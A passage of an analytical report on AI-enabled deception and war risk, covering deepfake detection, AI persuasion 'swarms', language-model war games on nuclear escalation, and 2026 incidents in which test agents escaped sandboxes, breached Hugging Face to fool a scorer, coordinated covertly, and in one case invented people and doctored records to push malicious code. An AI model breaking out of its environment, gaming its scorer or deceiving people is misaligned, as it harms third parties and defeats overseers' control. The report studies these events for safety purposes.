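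Someone trying to turn a population against a rival over several years would have to keep renewing the effect as it faded. The fading would not matter if the plan only required an officer to believe a false report for twenty minutes.

### Cloned voices and fake video

Someone impersonating a trusted colleague may not need much of an argument to persuade people. The impersonation's success depends partly on whether people can recognise a fake, and results on this vary a great deal with the type of fake and the setting.

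In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people tried to tell real recordings from fakes produced in 138 ways. A typical participant was right about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. People who called themselves computer experts reached 72%. Commercial voice services made some of the fakes that were hardest to detect. Participants did worse on real speech than on most kinds of fake, because they often mistook real recordings for fakes. This is the problem described earlier, in which fear of forgeries makes honest reassurance harder to believe.

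People were far better at detecting fake sound in *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), a much smaller study that tested 80 people in person. Hearing and hard-of-hearing participants were right about 90% of the time when only the sound was fake. With video, accuracy can stay close to chance in conditions like those people meet online, according to the review of earlier work in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026). Simple instructions on what to look for help only slightly, if at all. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) adds that people tend to overestimate their ability to detect fakes, and that specialised detection software does considerably better.

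Even good detection would not protect a busy office on its own. If a minister's staff took 1,000 calls, one of them fake, and judged each voice correctly 67% of the time, they would have a two in three chance of catching the fake but would also suspect about 330 genuine callers. Software that was right 99% of the time would still raise about ten false alarms in the same calls. Staff who doubt a voice therefore need another way to check, most obviously by hanging up and calling back on a number they already have.

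These experiments test whether people can spot a fake from the recording alone, without calling the speaker back, and usually warn them that fakes are present. A real target gets no warning, but may know the voice well and can ask a question that only the real person could answer. The 2008 hoax on Pakistan's president needed no cloned voice because his staff did not call back. A better imitation mainly makes the hoaxer's job easier in an office that skips this step. Always calling back would make an office much harder to fool, however good the voice.

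### Faking a public

A deceiver might also use AI to make a view seem widely held. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), which Schroeder and colleagues later published in *Science*, warns of "swarms" of AI agents that pose as ordinary people online. Simple bots already repeat the same message to make an opinion look popular. The agents in a swarm would keep up separate personalities, adapt their messages to each community and coordinate with one another. It would look to readers as if people with little in common had reached the same view independently, an effect Schroeder and colleagues call "synthetic consensus".

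They also say that thousands of invented people could harass a politician or journalist in what looked like a spontaneous wave of anger, and that a swarm could fill the web with chatter that developers then use to train new AI models. Those models might repeat the swarm's claims to people who had never seen the original posts.

Under the theories of war, a faked consensus could make war more likely. If leaders wrongly believed their own public demanded action, they would overestimate how much backing down would hurt them. They might also mistake faked public anger in a rival country for a sign of what its government was about to do. The cruder bots in the 2017 campaign against Qatar may have made the blockade look more popular.

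Experiments support some parts of this proposal. They show that language models can hold persuasive conversations, and that cheap models can do it nearly as well as expensive ones. For the rest, Schroeder and colleagues reason from what agents can do separately to what thousands of them might do together. They have no experiment in which a swarm shifts a real community's opinion. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on the danger in Mali and Ethiopia, describes the full capabilities as "emerging rather than entrenched". It also calls for researchers to define signs for recognising a swarm, such as how its accounts persist, adapt and divide up their tasks.

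The conversation experiments are a poor substitute for such a test. Most people would meet a swarm as posts in a feed, and Hackenburg's 2025 study found that written messages persuade less than conversations. But a swarm is supposed to work by making a view look common, and an experiment with one person and one chatbot cannot measure that effect.

### Manipulation that nobody asked for

In nearly all of these studies the model was following instructions, but the Gemini 3 Pro experiment partly tested whether a model would manipulate people without being told to. Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it not to deceive people or invent information. Without any instruction to manipulate, 8.8% of its replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, which included appeals to fear or guilt and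 false urgency. When the model was explicitly told to use such tactics, 30.3% did. Another language model identified the tactics, and an appeal to fear is not necessarily a lie. The false claims in Hackenburg's 2025 study may also have been mistakes rather than lies, since the models were told to use high-quality facts. The bluffing in Payne's war games was more clearly deceptive, but it was aimed at other models. These results make it plausible that a model with a goal will sometimes use dishonest means without being told to. In the persuasion experiments, however, people supplied the goal, and Musk's scenario also requires a model to decide that a war would serve its goal.

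### Officers, real stakes and the chance to check

In late 2025 NATO ran a much more relevant test, of how AI-made content affects experienced military planners. The planners received detailed, verified reports that there was no imminent threat, along with a deepfake news video that suggested otherwise. Rauschenbach reports in *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation* that they ordered military action against a fictional region because of the video. She writes that participants repeatedly ignored accurate reports "in favor of a single fabricated video", and that time pressure contributed.

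If that account is accurate, this is the most worrying result here, because a fake led people with the right training to order the use of force. But Rauschenbach works for Reality Defender, which made the fake video and sells software for detecting such fakes. Her article does not give the number of planners, mention a comparison group that saw no video, or explain whether anyone could phone to check. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness* repeats the company's account and adds no independent evidence. People in an exercise also know that nobody will die, and may assume that a dramatic video is there for them to act on.

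A larger study of military personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), points towards more caution. It tested how a close copy of a real AI system that helps choose targets affected the decisions of 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that participants tended to distrust the system's advice, especially when an attack could do a lot of collateral damage. Features that explained the system's reasoning reduced this distrust. The study is more relevant to AI error and escalatory advice than to deception, because its participants knew that a machine was advising them, whereas the target of a deepfake believes the evidence comes from a camera or a colleague.

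Neither study combined trained officials, real stakes and a chance to verify information. Experiments on the public often remove that chance deliberately. Liu and colleagues banned web searches because participants could have looked up the quiz answers, and Akbulut and colleagues stopped participants from leaving the browser window so they wouldn't discover that the charities were invented. These restrictions were sensible for measuring persuasion, but they prevented the kind of checking that ended the scares of 2008 and 2013.

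Experiments will probably continue to lack real stakes, because no ethics board would let researchers bring two armies closer to war. Giving participants a chance to check information would be much easier. An exercise could show a fake video to some command teams and not to others, leave the telephones working, and record how many teams called someone before giving an order.

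## Experiments with language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, several groups of researchers have tested how language models act in simulated crises. They give a model a country, an enemy and a list of options, and see which options it picks. Researchers can't risk a real war to learn how a leader would handle one, but they can repeat a simulated crisis as often as their budget allows.

The results of these experiments are relevant to whether an AI would give escalatory advice, but they are not evidence that an AI would plot a war. In every war game or crisis scenario, the researchers described the situation, told the model which country it was acting for, and included the use of force in the list of options.

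### The first war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the earliest of these games. Eight copies of the same model each governed an invented country, loosely based on a real one. On each of 14 simulated days, every copy chose from 27 actions, from sending messages and negotiating trade deals to launching a nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world effects and did not tell them they were in a simulation.

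All five models tested escalated to some degree, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. The countries tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases one of them used nuclear weapons. Sudden jumps in hostility were hard to predict.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) added a comparison with people by having national security experts and language models play the same two-move crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the others, the models differed systematically from the experts and could be more aggressive. Their aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had a model write out a discussion among the players or simply state the team's decision. The written discussions were poor imitations of real ones, with the players hardly responding to one another.

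Simple changes can reduce some of this aggression. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran Rivera's peaceful starting scenario with Mistral-7B, a small free model with relatively little safety training. Each action carried a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. Lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, cut the average score by 48%. Asking it to write down thoughts on de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%. Nuclear attacks, which had averaged about two in every three games, stopped.

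Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security work are premature. Ten games per setting with one small model is weak evidence for that conclusion. Hostility still rose over the 14 days in every setting, and the scores don't show whether the calmer countries achieved any of their aims. If adding fewer than 50 words can make a model more peaceful, a different addition of similar length might make it more warlike.

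### Payne's nuclear tournament

Payne's simulation, published in February 2026, used newer models and a much richer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against itself. The models led two fictional superpowers based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had more nuclear weapons and Beta had the larger army.

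On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. Both players moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's signal or action until the turn was over. The actions formed a ladder of 30 rungs. Payne gave each rung a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only written descriptions. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had acted more forcefully, and a large enough lead won the game.

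Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even a warning, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher on the escalation ladder. The software notified only that model that the change was accidental.

Each model took part in 14 games. The win counts below leave out the games that models played against themselves.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
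|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Games in which it reached a limited nuclear strike or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached a nuclear threat against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

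In 95% of the games, at least one side went as far as a limited nuclear strike. But before the last turn of a game, the models went that far in only 28 of about 616 choices, or less than 5%. Both figures include two higher rungs that are only threats to destroy cities, so they may slightly overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons.

Eight of the 30 rungs were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and the models used none of them. Opposing models de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level moves that Payne could check, and after 27% of the 285 explicit conditional threats.

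### One turn of the game

In the scenario for one game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, the enemy was trying to overthrow the government, and defeat would end the country's independence. After 20 turns, the side with more territory would win. By turn 19, GPT-5.2 was behind. On turn 18, it had signalled a nuclear threat but carried out a large conventional attack instead.

At the start of turn 19, GPT-5.2 noted that it was losing on the only measure that counted and predicted that Gemini would expand its own use of nuclear weapons. Gemini had noted that GPT-5.2 often failed to do what it announced, and predicted an all-out conventional attack.

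GPT-5.2 then signalled an "Expanded Nuclear Campaign" (rung 725) and chose that as its action. It described several small nuclear strikes on military targets in the disputed territory, well away from cities, and called the move "controlled". The accident rule then moved the choice up three rungs to rung 1,000, a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres, and the game ended.

Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for not following through. But its signal on that turn was honest, though Gemini could not see it in time, and Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had planned the surprise. Some of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out nuclear war, but the main text makes clear that an accident took it to that level, both in this game and in the other one where it got there.

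### Bluffs, deadlines and accidents

Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when it took mild action, but usually went further than announced when it moved into the nuclear rungs. Its opponents could see this record but didn't adjust. GPT-5.2 more often did less than it had announced, while Gemini sometimes did more and sometimes less.

The game rewarded players for catching the other side off guard. Bluffing an enemy in a crisis that Payne had set up is also very different from deceiving one's own users to create a crisis.

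Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than anything else did. It reached a limited nuclear strike in one of the six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Payne suspects that safety training had made the model reluctant to escalate but had not ruled escalation out, so the prospect of certain defeat could overcome its reluctance. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it very restrained.

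The deadline may not be the only cause of the difference. Payne attached deadlines to particular scenarios, and some of those also had much higher stakes, such as the fall of the government or an imminent nuclear attack. The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the stakes, though he thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadline was the cause.

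One of the timed scenarios resembles the false warnings discussed earlier. Each side receives intelligence that the other is preparing a massive nuclear attack, and learns that whoever strikes first will probably survive. Under the earlier rule for when to strike, *L*₁ is small, *L*₂ is enormous and *q* is high, so a leader who believes the report should attack. Gemini attacked, and by turn four it had launched an all-out nuclear war. This was the only time in the tournament that a model deliberately chose the top rung.

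Claude doubted the report. It wrote that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate and that acting on a flawed warning could cause the war it was trying to prevent. It opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, and went on to win. The other model, given the same alarming report, did the opposite and fared worse. This is only one pair of examples, but it is the tournament's best evidence of how an AI adviser might treat false information.

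Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. This is about what one would expect, since a 10% risk on each nuclear-level move adds up to a 65% chance of at least one accident over ten such moves.

The prompts invited the models to consider telling the opponent that an escalation had been unintended, but none did. Some treated seeming reckless as an advantage. Their opponents had no information about the accident and interpreted the escalation as deliberate aggression. In 2008, a telephone call between governments calmed the crisis over the hoax call to Pakistan's president. A leader who relied on one of these models after a real accident might not be advised to tell the other side that it was unintended.

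### Direct questions about nuclear policy

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models what a state should do, instead of having them play a game. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that has developed military decision systems for the US government. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The rest covered arms control, whether a state should build nuclear weapons, and what to do when another state is building them.

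The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by putting different real countries in the leading role and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Of all the models, ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23%. Both are Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were to threaten nuclear force rather than use it. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude never did.

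The models often gave inconsistent answers. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. If a model recommends a nuclear option 20% of the time in response to a particular question, the chance that it does so at least once in five attempts is about 67%. An official who already wanted to threaten nuclear force could keep asking until the model recommended it. But a more consistent model is not necessarily more cautious. Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9% of cases.

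A model's behaviour in a crisis also did not reliably predict its views on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than most. When asked whether a state should build nuclear weapons, all eight models advised against it at least 99% of the time.

### The same decision in Japanese

Most of this research used English, but some models respond differently in other languages. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise an imaginary country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest for a resource. Alpha has nuclear weapons and its rival, Beta, does not. Launching them destroys Beta and wins the contest at once, with no possibility of retaliation. Touchent varied whether Alpha was losing, level or comfortably ahead, and ran each version 30 times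 in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

With the two sides level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. With Alpha comfortably ahead, it launched in 40% of English runs and never in Japanese. When Alpha was losing badly, the model launched nearly as often in Japanese (90%) as in English (97%). Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese, but only when Alpha was ahead (13%, compared with 53% in English). Five other models launched in most runs in every language, including GPT-5.2, whose rate never fell below 93%.

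The language in which the model reasoned mattered most. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Sonnet to do its analysis in Japanese, its launch rate fell from 93% to 37%. Switching only the prompt to Japanese made much less difference. Adding an instruction to do all the analysis in English had raised Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to 93%, an odder result that got less attention. This seemingly neutral instruction had nearly as large an effect as the change of language.

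Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses on the victims, and that a model reasoning in Japanese picks up this way of thinking. The models' explanations partly support this. Sonnet used moral language more often in Japanese than in English. In the English runs with Alpha ahead, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral language and 11 of the 17 where it did not. But the Japanese word for Hiroshima appeared only once in 8,646 explanations, and Touchent could not examine the training data. A Claude model also translated the prompts, which might have affected the results for Claude, though not for Gemini.

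### Why the results differ

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, and its willingness to use nuclear weapons ranged from almost never to almost always.

| Task | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Advise a real state, with five options and no score (Jensen and colleagues) | Recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers |
| Lead a fictional superpower with no deadline (Payne) | Reached a limited nuclear strike or higher in 1 game of 6 |
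| Lead a fictional superpower with a deadline (Payne) | Reached a limited nuclear strike or higher in all 8 games |
| Make the final move against an enemy that cannot retaliate (Touchent) | Launched in every English run |

Some of the difference between the top and bottom of the table, but not most of it, comes from what each study counted. A model has many chances to use a weapon during a game but only one when it answers a single question. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a model that used a weapon on just 2% of its turns would use one at least once in 28% of 16-turn games.

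The simulations' rules explain more of the models' behavior. Touchent told the model in its prompt that its leaders expected it to win, and launching was the only move that guaranteed a win. Payne's game transferred territory to the more aggressive side, so a model that always chose the milder action would steadily lose territory. His scenarios also encouraged aggression. In one, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". Jensen and colleagues did not keep score or name a winner, and their models chose nuclear force far less often.

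The list of options can also make a model look more hostile than it is. In their arms control questions, Jensen and colleagues let models choose only whether to cooperate, and Gemini refused 69% of the time. When the researchers repeated a few of these questions with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. In the escalation scenarios, only 19% of answers rejected the listed options. But missing options can't explain all of the hostility, since Payne offered eight kinds of concession and the models chose none of them.

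Wording had a smaller effect in Jensen's study than in Touchent's. DeepSeek chose nuclear options 8 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.2 chose them 4 points more often, when given sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. These sentences made no significant difference for five of the eight models.

Naming a real country made a larger difference. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of the answers when North Korea was making the decision, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Games with invented countries could not have revealed this. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Many answers for China, for instance, mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. In an earlier study that Elbaum and Panter describe, models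 were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain. That study covered many kinds of intervention, not only nuclear force, which may be why its ranking was so different.

### Are the models only playing?

The models may escalate because they treat the simulation as a game in which nobody dies. The best evidence for this objection comes from Touchent's experiment. When Alpha is comfortably ahead, it will win without launching, so a model that gave any weight to the lives of Beta's people should hold back. Yet GPT-5.2 launched every time in English. It is more likely that GPT-5.2 treated Beta as part of a game, since the prompt described an academic game and never mentioned any people, than that it doesn't care about killing millions of people. When Touchent asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer.

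People also do things in games that they might not do in office. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a set of war games with military officers, officials and academics in which some groups could hack their opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of those groups launched a nuclear attack. These figures are not estimates of how many real officials would start a nuclear war.

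The models in Rivera's study escalated even though they were not told that they were in a simulation, which partly answers the objection. But the countries were named after colours, so a model might well have guessed that the crisis was simulated.

Real officials have begun to consult these systems. In July 2023, Bloomberg reported that the US Department of Defense was testing five language models as military planners, according to Rivera and colleagues. Elbaum and Panter imagine a staff officer in Europe who gives a model the latest Russian troop movements and asks how to deter an attack. The analyst whose chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo was doing real intelligence work.

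This makes the question more urgent, but a war game is still not a good way to answer it. The staff officer would not tell the model to win by any means or award it territory for aggression. The officer's request is much more like Jensen's questions, and in answering those the models hardly ever recommended using nuclear weapons. They did recommend threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model, and a government that followed such advice would run a serious risk.

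Even Jensen's questions differ from real use. An officer could ask follow-up questions, and a military system would come with its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which might change its answers. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system in the form people will use. They also had no human experts answer the same questions, so nobody knows whether experienced advisers would suggest a nuclear threat less often than in 8% or 22% of answers. Of the studies described here, only Lamparth's compared models with human experts in the same crisis, and it used models that are now more than two years old.

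### How people respond to machines in a crisis

A model's advice does harm only if somebody follows it. Rivera and colleagues worry that leaders with too much information and too little time will come to approve a model's proposals almost automatically. The Israeli military personnel in *Black Box Warfare*, by contrast, tended to distrust a targeting system's advice. Both reactions are plausible, since people may hesitate to bomb a building on a machine's recommendation yet readily accept its summary of a thousand intelligence reports. None of the war games with language models tested how leaders respond to such advice, because no human leader had to accept or reject the model's choice.

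Schwartz and Horowitz studied how people react when an enemy's threat involves a machine. Threats to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed country are hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite destruction in return. Schelling compared such confrontations to two drivers speeding towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other has to. A leader who lets a computer decide whether to launch might gain a similar advantage.

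In one experiment, participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to send missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Some read that Vladimir Putin would decide whether to respond with nuclear weapons. Others read that an AI system would launch a nuclear weapon automatically if Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack. Among 800 members of the British public, those who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher and were less willing to defy the threat. A second public sample, who read a less dramatic version, also found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was not statistically significant.

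The participants included 117 British members of Parliament, who read both versions. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether Putin or a computer was in charge, but their support for defying the threat was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when nobody could reason with the decision-maker, or may have thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down from a machine.

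Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) summarised the research for a wider audience in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, writing that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. The MPs, whose reactions matter most, were more willing to back down but did not find the threats more credible. The effect on their willingness was also modest, at less than a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, and they were answering a questionnaire rather than facing a real attack.

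Still, a government that believed these results would have a reason to automate its nuclear weapons, although most nuclear-armed states have said they will keep humans in control of them. The system in the scenario fires when its sensors indicate a NATO attack, so a faulty reading or a forged signal could set it off. A deceiver would not need to convince a president or a general, and there might be no time to call the other side and check.

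## What AI systems have done on real computer networks

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into another company's systems to try to get a better score. Nobody had given them that option, whereas the models in the war games picked their moves from lists that researchers had written. Musk's scenario requires a system that can enter networks without authorization. Before this incident, the best evidence for that step came from thefts by human hackers.

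### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had spent a weekend moving through part of the company's network. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it didn't know whose system it was or which model powered it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own.

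OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. To measure the models' full ability, the company had switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking. The agents worked on isolated virtual computers with no direct internet connection. But they could access an internal store of software packages, and they exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

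OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the trouble had begun in May, when agents in training that it meant to work alone started leaving notes for one another in the package store. On 8 July, agents stuck on ExploitGym tasks set up a new message board there. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research later studied the records at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

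METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first thought they were after the test's answers. Within hours of meeting on the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they got each flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have handed in their flags on the first night, and the attack did not raise their scores.

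Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined it anyway. One held back until another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical."

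The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator access to one cluster of machines and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with hacking tests, according to a later Hugging Face timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and data. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

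### Who noticed, and what is still missing

Hugging Face detected the intruders with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. Its staff then tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. So the staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own computers.

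OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice what its agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that nobody needed to stop it. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked out the package store. OpenAI removed the access they had gained and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. On 17 July, the company asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, after another alert.

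Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. In a letter of 2 September, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released the logs either. METR's agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions, and nearly all the records METR reviewed came from 7 to 13 July. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how their training had produced this behaviour.

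### Other disclosures that summer

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts described the tests as a simulation without internet access, but someone had left the connection open.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and each time it continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran. It had concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the computers was 2026. An internal research model stopped once it decided that its target was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in records that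 its first search had missed.

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, comes closer to what Musk feared. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the agents were deliberately given internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's real maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused to approve the code.

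Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, so this was a small, unsuccessful case of AI-initiated deception. AISI is not sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it believed the situation was a fictional test.

OpenAI (2026) also disclosed in August that two outside testers had seen its models go beyond the limits of their tests. In early September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not made the episode public. No American law required it to, though European rules may have required it to tell regulators. Fortune (2026) reported that the European Commission confirmed it had received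 a report but would not say when it arrived. Outsiders found the wiki posts because the site had kept its edit history, and other incidents may have left no public trace.

### Compared with Musk's investor

| | Musk's imaginary trading system | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal they received | Make a portfolio more valuable | Pass a test of hacking skill |
| What they broke into | An airline's server | Hugging Face, and parts of OpenAI |
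| Whom they set out to deceive | Soldiers with a missile launcher | An automatic scorer |
| Political result they sought | A war | None |
| Harm | A downed airliner and an international crisis | Stolen passwords, code and data, and weeks of repairs |
| What they gained | A profit | Nothing |

The top half of the table supports Musk, because a narrow goal did lead to an intrusion that nobody had asked for, without any hostility to the victim. The real case is less surprising than his, since OpenAI had asked its agents to hack something and they hacked the wrong thing, whereas nobody had asked Musk's investor to hack at all. But an agent in training on 8 May had only been given a spreadsheet to complete. When it couldn't open some linked files, it tried to force its way through the package store to the internet. The attempt failed, but going from an office task to an attempted break-in is the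 kind of step Musk had in mind.

The July incident offers much less evidence of agents deceiving people. METR found that the agents' stated reasons for tampering with records always concerned the scorer and never human readers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. The worst example his team found was a misleading description attached to malicious code. One agent suggested politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and told the others this might be an ethical problem, and another agent told it not to send the email.

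These agents could get into a technology company's network, which makes it harder to dismiss the step in Musk's story where the AI gains access. Military command networks are better guarded, and nobody has reported an AI agent entering one on its own initiative.

An intrusion might also cause a crisis without any deception. Schneier asked his readers to imagine that a Chinese company's model had attacked Hugging Face, and wrote, "This would be an international crisis." Hugging Face did not learn who was responsible until about a week after it had shut the agents out, and linking them to OpenAI required records from both companies. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A defence ministry that found foreign agents in its network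 during a confrontation might be less forgiving, and it would have to rely on a rival's word that the agents had been trying to pass a test.

### A warning, or a badly sealed test?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of AI systems. Its technical report also describes it more reassuringly, as an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and bad influence from other agents all at once. If it was an outlier, the main lesson is to build better test environments.

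There is considerable evidence for this view. The safeguards were off, the prompts called for hacking, and some of the tasks had no solution. When OpenAI later tested its models on ExploitGym with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, their tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell, in some comparisons by a factor of more than 100. But models run so many times that even a much lower rate can produce many failures. If, hypothetically, one run in ten had gone wrong before, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 1,000 bad runs in every million.

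Flaws in the test environment's isolation also don't explain what the agents did once they were outside it. Agents that could reach other systems could still decline to break into them, and a few did decline. OpenAI's agents also had to breach the isolation themselves.

In July, Anthropic described its own cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the set-up was more at fault than the model. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both the set-up and the model. It had at first accepted that Claude attacked real systems because Claude thought they were simulated. That belief could be an honest mistake, or it could be a convenient belief that let the model continue its task.

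To find out which, Anthropic restarted its models from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. A model that was honestly mistaken should stop when the evidence improves. When Mythos 5 saw clearer signs that it was on the real internet, it admitted that real harm was more likely but mostly attacked anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model that had stopped by itself had done so by luck, since it kept going in most of the reruns.

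These results suggest that the leaky test wasn't the whole problem, at least for Mythos 5. But they don't show that any system had plans of its own. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to escape oversight in any of its incidents.

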